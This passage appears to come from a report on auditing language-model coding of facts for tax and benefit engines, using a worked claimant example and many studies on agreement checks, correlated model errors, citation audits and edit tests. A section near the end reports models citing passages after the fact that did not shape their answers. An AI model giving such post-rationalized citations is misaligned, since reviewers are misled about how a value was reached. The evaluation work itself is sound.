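With GPT-4.1, the pair gave 47 right answers, no wrong ones and 53 abstentions. It rejected all eight wrong answers from the single coding, but also 40 of the 87 right ones. This loss was unavoidable because the pair accepted a right answer only when both methods found it, and GPT-4.1's direct calculations were right in only 48 cases. With no errors in 47 answers, the residual error rate could still be up to about 6%.

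GPT-5 calculates better, and pairing its Prolog coding with its prose answer gave 71 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 24 abstentions. The residual error was 6.6%, against 6.7% for two codings, but the pair sent 14 more cases in every 100 to a person. In the five wrong cases, GPT-5 reached the same incorrect dollar figure in Prolog and in prose. Errors that occur with both methods probably come from how the model reads the case or understands the statute.

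Changing the method clearly helped with DeepSeek-R1. Its direct calculations were right in 74 cases, far more than its codings. Pairing a coding with a direct calculation gave 32 right answers and 2 wrong ones, compared with 20 right and 3 wrong for two codings. The benefit of using a different method seems to depend heavily on that method's own accuracy.

### What a caught error is worth

To compare wrong answers with abstentions, Jurayj and colleagues put a price on both. If $y_i$ is the true tax in case *i* and $\hat y_i$ is the system's answer, the expected cost per case is

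$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\begin{cases}\hat y_i-y_i & \text{if the answer is too high}\\ 0.2\,(y_i-\hat y_i) & \text{if it is too low by more than }\max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1\,y_i)\\ \$270 & \text{if the system abstains}\\ \$0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A taxpayer who pays too much loses the excess, and one who pays far too little owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, the rate US law sets for a substantial understatement. The $270 is the US tax agency's figure for what an average American spends on filing. The formula leaves out the cost of running the models, which is less than a dollar per question.

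For GPT-5, the second run raised the expected cost per case from $15.78 to $29.28. In the paper's text, the lower figure is for the two-run system, but in its table that figure is for the single run. The table must be right, because the two-run system abstained in 10 of 100 cases, and those abstentions alone add $27.00 to its expected cost per case.

The same arithmetic separates the cost of errors from the cost of abstentions. GPT-5's single run abstained five times, which cost $13.50 per case, and its wrong answers cost another $2.28. Adding a second run removed three errors but left the cost of wrong answers at $2.28, so those three had apparently cost nothing, presumably because they understated the tax by too little to bring a penalty. The second run led to five more abstentions, which account for the whole increase of $13.50 per case. It would have saved money only if the three errors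 had cost more than $450 each on average.

GPT-4.1 also had three errors removed, and its expected cost fell from $247.99 to $40.08. The part due to wrong answers fell from $234.49 to $2.28 per case, so the three errors had cost more than $23,000 in total. The remaining $2.28 is the same as for the other model. Both models may have made the same error in the same case, but the totals aren't enough to tell. The paper's margin of error on the single-run cost is plus or minus $341.76, which is larger than the cost itself and shows how much the cost depends on a few wrong answers.

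A catch rate gives every error the same weight, so it is little help in judging whether a check is worth the abstentions it causes. The prices are also specific to tax filing. An agency deciding benefit claims would need different ones, starting with a price for wrongly refusing a claimant.

### The same result from different inputs

The two runs in this experiment had to agree on the tax but not on the facts behind it. As in Mara's claim earlier, a wrong coding can still lead to the right result. For example, one run might treat the course as a temporary absence and add the bonus to her salary, while the other counts only her days at home and forgets the bonus.

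| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Days lived with a relative | 200 | 178 |
| Hours of care a week | 21 | 21 |
| Earnings with bonuses | 15,700 | 14,200 |
| Result | refused | refused |

Mara is refused in run A because she earned too much, and in run B because she did not live with her father for long enough. Comparing only the results would not reveal this difference, so the refusal would be accepted. If the agency kept run B's coding, it would give Mara the wrong reason and put a wrong earnings figure on her file.

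The problem is worse for yes/no results, because two wrong ones always match. Different mistakes are much more likely to produce different tax amounts, so comparing results would probably catch a smaller share of errors in an eligibility engine than in SARA's tax cases.

The alternative is to compare the codings input by input, with a rule for each type. Dates and yes/no findings must match exactly, amounts must match to the unit that the statute uses, and text must match after the program has standardized spelling and abbreviations. For Mara, this flags the days and the earnings for a reviewer to check. Prolog facts need an extra step because one run may name a marriage `alice_and_bob` and another `marriage_1`. A program has to work out which events correspond before it can compare their dates.

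Comparing more values also produces more false alarms. If a coding has 12 inputs and two runs differ harmlessly on each of them 1% of the time, independently, these differences alone will flag about 11% of codings. To sort these out, a program can run the engine on every combination of the disputed values and call a person only if the results differ. Mara's two disputed inputs give four combinations, and the dispute matters because she would receive the supplement with 200 days and earnings of 14,200. If both runs had entered 15,700, she would be refused on either day count, so nobody would need to interpret "lived with" to settle her claim. This method saves work only where the right value is among the disputed ones, and it leaves uncertain values on file.

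Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, compared codings input by input on real legal text. They had GPT-5.6 Terra extract named values twice from each of 200 descriptions of driving under the influence in Slovak criminal judgments. They also ran two other models. Law students coded every description in duplicate, and another person resolved their disagreements to produce the correct values. The table gives Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 1 when codings match perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

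| Input | Terra with itself | With GPT-5 mini | With GPT-5 | With the correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Substance used | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Licence status | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Licence status is the most worrying row. If a judgment does not mention the driver's licence, the model has to decide whether to treat it as valid. Terra coded this input almost identically in both runs, but its values were right only 65.5% of the time. The other models often coded it differently, so comparing models would have flagged this input, while repeating Terra's run would not. The κ scores do not show how many matching values were wrong, so a catch rate cannot be calculated from them.

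A clearer definition improved the coding of licence status most. Under the original instructions, Terra's accuracy on this input was 28.2%, and the students agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Knap and colleagues also tested coding for a second offence, driving despite a ban, using fixed categories and formats from the start, and agreement was much higher. For the date of the offence, κ was 1.00 between runs and 0.98 against the correct values.

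For the input that recorded any additional traffic violation, however, κ was 0.60 between runs but 0.08 against the correct values. Additional violations were rare, and the model often omitted them. People omitted them too. In 18 of the 21 cases where two annotators disagreed, one had recorded a violation that the other had omitted. An agreement check can't detect an omission that both coders make, because their codings still match.

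Open-ended lists have the opposite problem, because an agreement check on them would raise an alarm very often, and many of the alarms would concern choices about what to include. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model extracted the legal issues from 50 tax judgments twice, with the same prompts, version, temperature and random seed. The two runs overlapped by 78.3%, on a measure that counts how much of each list appears in the other. Two human experts reached 88.1%.

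### How often different models share errors

A second model, even one from another company, may repeat the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

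More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the 71-model set, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with a larger rise in shared errors than having the same developer did. On the larger set, developer and architecture mattered more.

Agreement on wrong answers is even higher for legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

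Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is a bit too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above the models' average of about 0.75. It would have been a reasonable choice for someone without labels, who wouldn't know which model was best. The questions also tested what models remember about the law. Some depended on a document the models had not received or on a ruling from after their training, whereas a model coding facts is at least given the narrative.

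These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, while *q* covers all of the first model's errors, including those the second model exposes by answering correctly. If the second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, *q* is 0.3. Tan and colleagues report a figure closer to what a check needs. Of the questions on which one Qwen model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Those questions had no list of options, so there were many more ways to be wrong.

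For yes/no judgments, two wrong answers must be the same, and *q* can be worked out from the correlation between errors. If two judges are each wrong at rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

$$q = e + \rho\,(1-e).$$

Hossain and colleagues measured this correlation for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the task of judging which of two responses people preferred. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If *e* is 0.08, *q* is about 0.6, so a second judge of this kind would catch about 40% of the first one's errors, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 3.5%. GPT-4.1's second run on the tax cases caught a similar share of errors with about twice the false-alarm rate, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

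Weaker judges shared fewer errors with the strong ones. The errors of the study's strong models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of a group of small open models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so based on the group averages, a small model used as a second judge would catch about 57% of a strong model's errors and wrongly dispute about a third of its correct answers.

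Models with very different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with language models that reason in text before they grade. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The labels may explain part of this agreement. On graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters, possibly in part because the raters followed conventions that they never wrote down.

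Data extraction from medical papers is closer to coding a case. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models from different companies extract 22 values from each of 91 articles on brain imaging. All four agreed on 910 of 1,994 values. Of those 910, 85.8% matched the experts' value exactly, and 95.3% matched when reviewers accepted different wordings of the same thing.

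Agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness for values that required interpretation. Unanimous answers matched the experts' exactly 96.6% of the time for simple values and 38.1% of the time for complex ones. The second figure rests on 21 answers, because the models hardly ever agreed on complex values, and requiring an exact match understates their accuracy. The check therefore sends nearly all the difficult inputs to a person and doesn't establish that the few it accepts are correct. In a legal coding, the difficult inputs would often be those that need fact characterization.

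In a smaller study, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted 384 values from eight surgical papers. Both models were fully correct on 82% of the values and both were incorrect on 3.9%. GPT-5.2 did not get 56 values fully correct, and Gemini did not get 45 of those fully correct either. Many were partial answers that left out a minor detail, such as a range. The study counts nearly all the values that both models got partly right as agreements, so an agreement check would have accepted about half of GPT-5.2's faulty values.

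### How a fixed system agrees while wrong

A coding system needs no special training to pass an agreement check with wrong values. Its ordinary set-up can be enough.

The two runs may share instructions and examples. In the tax experiment, both codings of a case followed the same five worked examples. If one example treats a payment as wages, both runs may wrongly do the same with a similar-looking payment in a new case. A second model given the same prompt could also make this error. Using different examples for the second run would make such errors easier to catch, but Jurayj and colleagues did not test this.

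Default values can make two codings match when neither run found a value. In SARA, an event with no recorded start counts as true at any time before it ends. If two runs both omit a couple's wedding date, the engine treats the couple as married in earlier years too, and both runs produce the same wrong tax. Comparing the codings input by input also misses the omission if the engine has already filled in the defaults. Comparing them before that, with "not stated" as a separate value, at least shows a reviewer that both runs left the date blank.

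The check also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so a second run nearly copies the first and the check catches almost nothing. Even a higher temperature may not expose misreadings the model makes consistently. Knap and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and Terra's two runs still matched closely on licence status.

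Choosing the most repeatable model is not a safe way to avoid this problem. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after accounting for benchmark scores.

The number of requests can also affect agreement. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 answered six linked questions about a legal deadline, such as the effective deadline, the number of days late and whether the claim was in time. When each question went in a separate request, the answers contradicted one another in four of seven cases. When all six went in one request, there were no contradictions, but the verdict was right in four cases, compared with five when the questions were separate. Seven cases are too few to show that accuracy fell, but the contradictions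 disappeared without any gain in accuracy. A model that fills in a whole coding at once can produce values that are consistent with one another even when some are wrong.

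## Audits of the passages cited for each coded value

A citation check compares each coded value with the passage cited for it in the narrative, so it could expose a misreading that every run repeats. An agreement check would miss that error because it only compares codings with one another.

The test has three steps. A program first confirms that the quoted words occur in the narrative. A person or a model then judges whether those words support the value. The last step is to search the rest of the narrative for anything that changes the value. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for collecting data on battery ageing, turns the first two steps into a formal rule. Unless the model abstains, its quotation must occur in the source and entail the value, meaning that the value has to be right whenever the quoted passage is true.

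Suppose that Mara's narrative runs to several pages, with "She earned 14,200 in 2025" on the first page and the bonus of 1,500 on the fourth. Three wrong values would then fare like this:

| Coded value | Cited passage | In the narrative? | Supports the value? | Does another passage change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of 13,900 | "after 1,800 in course fees" | no | – | – |
| 3 hours of care a week | "three hours of care a day" | yes | no | – |
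| Earnings of 14,200 | "She earned 14,200 in 2025" | yes | yes | yes, the bonus |

The invented course fees fail the audit immediately, and the wrong unit fails when a judge compares the passage with the value. But the value for Mara's earnings passes, because the cited sentence about her salary is genuine, concerns her earnings, and contains the number in the field. Only a search of the other pages can reveal the missing bonus.

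### Whether the quotation exists

Checking that each quotation appears exactly in the source text takes almost no computation, and with some models it rejects many values. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026), a model extracted traits such as adult size and toxicity from descriptions of about 410,000 species. The model abstained on 37% of 10.8 million candidate values. A filter rejected about 15% of the values the model gave because their quotations did not occur in the text. A second filter, for values outside the permitted list or range, rejected only about 0.1%.

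Some of these alarms can be false, depending on what counts as a match. Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, used a strict test that ignores only capitals and spacing, and a looser one that also ignores punctuation. Under the looser test, a different kind of dash does not make a quotation look invented. When Wang ran a second match on the stored values, nearly 10% of the quotations failed, although every stored value had already passed the filter. Many of the failed quotations came from a separate data field that the second match did not search, and others contained quotation marks that the database stored differently.

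A genuine quotation is also weak evidence that the coded value is right. Rogic and colleagues found that GPT-4o's quotations were typically accurate and that curators could verify them quickly, but the model correctly annotated only 77% of experiments for mouse strain and 59% for cell line. A paper can mention a strain that its experiment did not use, and a quotation of that mention would pass a check that the quoted text appears in the paper.

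Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, came closest to testing this check on coded values. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked them to code only whether each trial admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could abstain. In one condition they returned only the label, and in the other they also had to quote the abstract word for word. Each model coded every trial three times in each condition.

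The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and mistaken labels into one number, where 1 is a perfect coding. The scores are ranges because each of the three models took a turn as the judge of support.

| Model | F1, all labels given | F1, exact quotations only | Labels judged supported | F1, supported labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 74–79% | 0.924–0.947 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.945 | 0.946 | 48–59% | 0.932–0.951 |
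| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 67–74% | 0.856–0.917 |

Checking that each quotation matched the source exactly made almost no difference to accuracy. The check rejected only 1% to 3.5% of the quotations, and about 22% of Claude's labels with exact quotations were still wrong. Even if all of Claude's labels with rejected quotations had been wrong, the check would have caught only about 14% of its wrong labels.

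Requiring the models to quote passages also changed their labels. All three models abstained slightly more often. Claude's accuracy, by majority vote over its three runs, fell from 78.5% to 72.5%, while the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were small enough to be due to chance. The quoting requirement alone can therefore make a model less accurate, even if nobody checks the quotes.

### Whether the passage supports the value

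Judging whether the quotations supported the labels improved accuracy more, particularly with Claude, but it also rejected many correct labels. About 95% of Gemini's labels were right when its quotations were exact, but the judges rejected 41% to 52% of its labels as unsupported. Even if they caught every wrong label, they must also have rejected more than a third of the correct ones, and the strictest judge nearly half. By the same reasoning, they rejected at least about 15% of GPT-5.2's correct labels.

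Many of these rejections probably reflect a badly chosen quotation rather than a wrong label. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in medical answers. The study gave fourteen models 222 questions and sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach an exact quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%.

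When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, it was usually missing a detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quotation confirmed the dose but not the week. When a judge model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had been given, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A reviewer who treated every poorly quoted claim as wrong would therefore have flagged many claims that the sections supported.

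The trial labels suggest that the gap remains for coded values, even though a coded value is usually a smaller claim than a sentence of medical advice and should be easier for a passage to support.

Audits of citations to whole documents find similar gaps. SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, splits a model's answer into statements and checks each against its cited source. They tested five models on 1,200 medical questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 judged the pairs and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version, at least half of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a working link did not guarantee support, even for models that looked up sources before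 answering.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations that three models had attached to answers about open biomedical questions. All led to real records. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second judge model classed 10.6% as the wrong paper. The audit detected no association between citing a wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer, although it did not prove the two independent. If the two were also unrelated in codings, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a bad citation about whether the value was wrong. In the cancer trials, however, labels with supportive quotations were usually more accurate. How useful the check is probably depends on whether the model misreads the source or only chooses the wrong passage to quote.

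### Judges of legal citations

Most legal audits check citations to cases and statutes rather than coded facts, but in both tasks the judge must decide whether a text supports a proposition. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested fourteen configurations of models from three families on real citations that did not support the proposition in the text. The models caught nearly all the easy mismatches, but their catch rates on hard ones were 16 to 63 percentage points lower. At a high effort setting, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the citations to court opinions where the cited page did not support the proposition. The models tended to recognize the right legal topic without verifying the proposition itself. Prompts that tied the models to the cited page raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

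Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, run as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of them, but its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that nearly six in ten of its alarms were false. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so running this check on every input of every case would take a lot of computation.

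In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training labelled 148 statements from legal answers as supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited, without seeing the verdicts of the system's own judge model. The judge gave the same label as the annotators only 45.8% of the time (κ = 0.275). Often the judge and the annotators both found the support inadequate but chose different labels for the problem. The judge may therefore be more useful for deciding which values a person should review than the low agreement suggests.

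Zhang and colleagues' medical judge did far better, with κ values of 0.86 and 0.81 against two human annotators on 70 cases. The annotators were members of the research team and had presumably agreed on what counts as support, but legal readers may not agree on this.

### What a judge may assume

ContractNLI is a collection built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs contract text with a statement, and a label records whether the text entails the statement, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) suspected that the labels followed ordinary legal interpretation rather than strict logic, so they relabelled 400 items.

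A text counted as entailing a statement only if the statement could not be false while the text was true, even in a far-fetched case. Applying this test moved 71 items from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral. Only 20 other labels changed.

One contract covers whatever a party discloses, "regardless of the way or form" of the disclosure or of any record. Under the strict test, the statement that confidential information may include something said aloud is neutral, because it needs the extra assumption that speech is one of those forms, though a lawyer would surely draw that conclusion. Wang and colleagues then changed the statement to "Confidential Information may include recorded information", which the text entails. They wrote contrasting statements like this for part of the set, bringing it to 610 items.

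Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels (κ = 0.627). Most of their disagreements were between entailed and neutral, and a logician decided the final label. Comparing an automatic judge with such labels therefore partly measures its agreement with one logician's view of what a reader may assume.

Wang and colleagues also asked five models to classify the items using the strict guidelines. The figures are shares of all items.

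| Model | Neutral, called entailed | Entailed, called neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 4.2% |

All five models leaned towards finding support where the text gave none. The percentages count every item, so the error rates among the neutral items alone must be higher. Several of the models are old or small, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest for its date, made this error eight times as often as the opposite error.

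A citation check accepts an unsupported value if the judge labels a neutral statement as entailed. The judge may also make the same assumption as the coder. For example, a model might code 21 hours of care a week from "three hours a day" by assuming that Mara gives care every day. A judge that assumes the same will find the passage sufficient, and both will be wrong if she takes Sundays off.

Stricter judging reduces false support but also misses more real support. Wang and colleagues had the models translate text and statement into formal logic and then ran a solver, a program that tests whether the formulas can all be true together. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of neutral items called entailed fell from 17.4% to 8.2%, but the share of entailed items called neutral rose from 6.5% to 18.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first share fell to 3.9%, while the second rose only to 5.4%. Asking a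 model what the solver would conclude was not a reliable replacement for running it, because all five models sometimes reported results that the solver did not produce.

A strict check may be more useful if it finds the assumption and shows it to someone. Wang and colleagues propose that a solver identify the smallest set of added assumptions that would make a statement follow, and that a lawyer accept or reject them. For Mara's care hours, the question would be whether "a day" means every day of the week. An agency could answer it once and apply the answer to every narrative with the same wording.

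### Sums and silence

Some correct values do not appear in any single passage. Mara's correct earnings, 15,700, are the sum of her salary and her bonus, which are stated in separate sentences. A judge that looks at one passage at a time will reject this value and accept the incorrect 14,200.

The check has to allow several passages for one value and require the calculation that combines them. It is safer to make the components separate inputs, with one passage for the salary and another for the bonus, and let the engine add them. The engine could also compute the day count from a move-in date and the dates of any absence, all supplied by the model. The judge then only has to decide whether a passage supports a simple fact. But if the bonus field defaults to zero, a model that overlooks the bonus doesn't have to cite anything for it.

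That zero is an example of a value inferred from what the narrative leaves out. Narratives seldom include a statement that a claimant has no bonus, second job or other home. Requiring a passage for every "no" will therefore flag nearly every correct one, but without that requirement any omission can pass as a "no".

Knap and colleagues met this problem in their Slovak drink-driving judgments, where the model had to cite a passage for each value. Under the revised instructions, about two-thirds of its values for licence status were right, but its passage overlapped sufficiently with the annotators' passage in only 34.5% of cases, perhaps partly because a judgment that never mentions the licence has no passage to cite. Indirect evidence is easier to find for whether the driver refused a test, since a recorded breath reading suggests that the driver did not refuse. Knap and colleagues conclude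 that the instructions must specify which inferences the model may draw. *GANDR* also lists claims of absence as an edge case that its definitions of support do not yet handle.

BatteryLake requires abstention when no source states a value and counts any other answer as a hallucination. That works for a research database, where blanks are acceptable, but a benefits engine that needs a yes or no on whether a claimant has a second job would send almost every claim to a person. One compromise is to keep "unknown" separate from "no", as Handschuh and colleagues do, and use a written rule to determine when a missing fact counts as "no". Coding "no" because a fact is missing requires searching the whole narrative, since no single passage can establish that the fact is absent.

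### Whether another passage changes the value

Checking whether a quotation supports a coded value can miss an omission. In the cancer trials, most of the remaining errors were trials open to patients with either localized or metastatic disease that the models labelled as metastatic only. A model may quote a genuine, relevant passage about metastatic patients but overlook the evidence that patients with localized disease could also enrol. Quoting the sentence about Mara's salary without the evidence of her bonus is the same kind of omission.

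For some trials, the abstract lacked the information needed to code the trial correctly. The two human annotators initially disagreed on nine trials, and in seven of these the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease while the full paper showed that patients with localized disease were also eligible. The check fails in the same way when a narrative leaves out a second job.

When the fact is in the narrative, a simple program can sometimes find it by listing every amount and date that no input cites. In the wrong coding of Mara's claim, the list would include the 1,500 on page four, and a reviewer would see it. The list might also include her rent and her father's pension, which would be false alarms. It would miss a sentence such as "She still cleans offices on Saturdays", which contains no amount or date.

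A model can search for passages by their meaning as well as for numbers. The search by Zhang and colleagues, which recovered a lot of missing evidence in the medical guidelines, looked for passages that would support a claim. A search for omissions would have to look for passages that would change the coded value. That would mean rereading the whole narrative, and if the same model did it, it might overlook the same bonus.

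Long documents make this audit harder. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested extraction from 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy dropped from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than fifty, and models often stopped before the end of a long list. The benchmark comes from the makers of LlamaExtract, which ranked first on it, but the audit has to find the kind of omissions it describes. Searching a long file in sections, with a separate request for each input, would at least make it harder for the model to skip the last pages.

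### A passage found after the value

A cited passage can support a coded value without being the reason the model produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model may draw an answer from its training and then cite a passage that resembles it, which they call post-rationalization.

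In one test, researchers gave Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, real user questions and five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. They took short statements the model had cited, such as the words "Emperor penguin", and added them to other passages without any surrounding facts. Then they asked the questions again. Among answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else.

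The model apparently matched words to some extent. Wallat and colleagues describe up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but their experiment shows only that planted words can attract a citation. The original passage may still have influenced the original answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with an added control and found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

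If a passage fully supports a coded value and nothing else changes it, the value is right even if the model chose it before finding the passage. The value may be wrong when the passage supports it only partly. Suppose a model enters 200 days because most people who move in stay put, and then finds the sentence about 15 June. The sentence is genuine, and counting from that date gives 200, but the model never considered September. A reviewer may still take the citation as a sign that the model read the narrative carefully. Written explanations can mislead in the same way. In a set of Dutch insolvency cases, they diverged from the values the model had coded.

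### Short passages, blind reviewers and coding from the passages alone

A model can make the first two steps nearly meaningless by citing very long passages. If it cites Mara's whole narrative for every input, the cited words will exist and will include any evidence for the value. The judge then has to find the relevant sentence and decide what it means, which was the coder's original task, so the citation check becomes in effect a second coding.

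Limiting the length of quotations prevents this. Wang's quotations averaged 17 Chinese characters, and all 100 in a sample he reviewed himself supported their values. This is encouraging, but one person's review of his own system is weak evidence, and the sample left out the safety-critical traits. Short quotations can also omit words that matter. If the source said "She earned 14,200 that year, plus a bonus of 1,500", a model could stop quoting at the comma, and the judge, not seeing the bonus, would miss the error. It seems better to require at least one full sentence and show the sentences around it than to ask for the shortest possible quotation.

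A reviewer who sees the value first may also read the passage to fit it. With "3 hours a week" already on the screen, "three hours of care a day" is easy to misread. In value-blind review, the reviewer sees the passage and the definition of the input, writes down a value, and only then sees the model's value. *From Judgments to Issues* used this order for legal references, with annotators listing those in the judgment before looking at the model's list. The method should help catch wrong units, wrong dates and simple misreadings. It won't catch the missing bonus, because a careful reviewer who sees only the salary sentence will also write 14,200.

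The same holds for a second model that codes from the cited passages alone. It would probably expose an invented deduction, and it might convert three hours a day to 21 a week, which would reveal that the first model used the wrong unit. It would also flag a value that the first model guessed and then paired with a vaguely similar passage. But it cannot find the bonus, because it never receives page four. A second run on the full narrative would have some chance of finding it.

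In Knap and colleagues' system, the model first copies out the relevant words, a program marks them in the text, and a later step turns them into standard values. This order makes it less likely that a passage is picked to fit a value already chosen, but anything the first step fails to copy may never affect the value. To catch an omission like Mara's, someone needs to check the list of passages against the narrative, preferably before seeing the earnings figure.

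## Experiments that change details which should not matter

A coded value can depend on a detail that the model does not cite. A model might leave the bonus out of Mara's earnings more often if she is a cleaner than if she is a nurse, while citing the same passage in both cases. An irrelevant-edit check tests for this influence by changing the detail and having the model code the narrative again.

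Someone picks a detail that should not affect any input, such as Mara's occupation, and changes only that detail and any wording that depends on it. The model then codes the original and edited narratives in separate requests, because if it saw both together it could copy values from one to the other. A program compares the two codings input by input, using the same matching rules as an agreement check. An input has flipped if its value differs between the two codings.

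### Separating the edit from chance

A value can flip after an edit for reasons other than the edit. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 questions from real disputes, with the temperature at 0. The models sometimes picked the other party as the winner when asked exactly the same question again. Any flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which is how often the value changes without any edit.

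To get one, the model codes each version several times. For a given input, let *B* be the share of pairs with different values when one coding comes from each version. Let $W_0$ be the same share for pairs of codings of the original, and $W_1$ for pairs of codings of the edited version. Then

$$\text{excess flip rate} = B - \frac{W_0 + W_1}{2}.$$

Suppose the model omits the bonus in 10% of runs when Mara is a nurse and in 40% when she is a cleaner, and otherwise gets her earnings right. Then *B* is 42%, $W_0$ is 18% and $W_1$ is 48%. Ordinary variation accounts for 33%, the average of $W_0$ and $W_1$, so the excess is 9 percentage points. Subtracting only the original's 18% would give 24 points for this edit but −6 points for the reverse edit, from cleaner to nurse. Averaging the two baselines gives 9 points in both directions.

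If the model produces value *v* with probability $p_v$ on the original and $p'_v$ on the edited version, the expected excess equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_v (p_v - p'_v)^2,$$

which is zero only if the edit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The squaring makes effects look small, so it helps to report the shift itself as well, here 30 percentage points.

Even a shift that large takes many runs to establish. With ten runs of each version, we would expect one omission in one version and four in the other, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 30% of the time. With thirty runs of each, we would expect three and twelve, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Sixty runs is a lot for one edit to one narrative, so it makes more sense to measure the excess flip rate across hundreds of narratives, with two runs of each version.

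The baseline rate of flips between identical runs matters less when deciding whether to accept a single coding, because a flip caused by a random slip is also worth a reviewer's time. One run on an edited narrative takes the same computation as a second run on the original and should expose about as many slips, along with some errors that depend on the edited detail.

### Edits to Mara's claim

The table gives Mara's correct values before and after one irrelevant edit and two must-change edits, assuming that a temporary absence leaves residence intact.

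| Edit | Days with relative | Hours of care | Earnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 21 | 15,700 | refused |
| Nurse becomes teacher | 200 | 21 | 15,700 | refused |
| Bonus deleted | 200 | 21 | 14,200 | granted |
| Move on 25 June instead of 15 June | 190 | 21 | 15,700 | refused |

The occupation edit cannot expose a model that always overlooks bonuses, or one that gives everyone the same values, so the check also needs must-change edits. After the bonus is deleted from the narrative, a model that overlooks bonuses enters the right value, 14,200. The check therefore has to test whether earnings fall by 1,500 between the two narratives, not just whether the second value is right.

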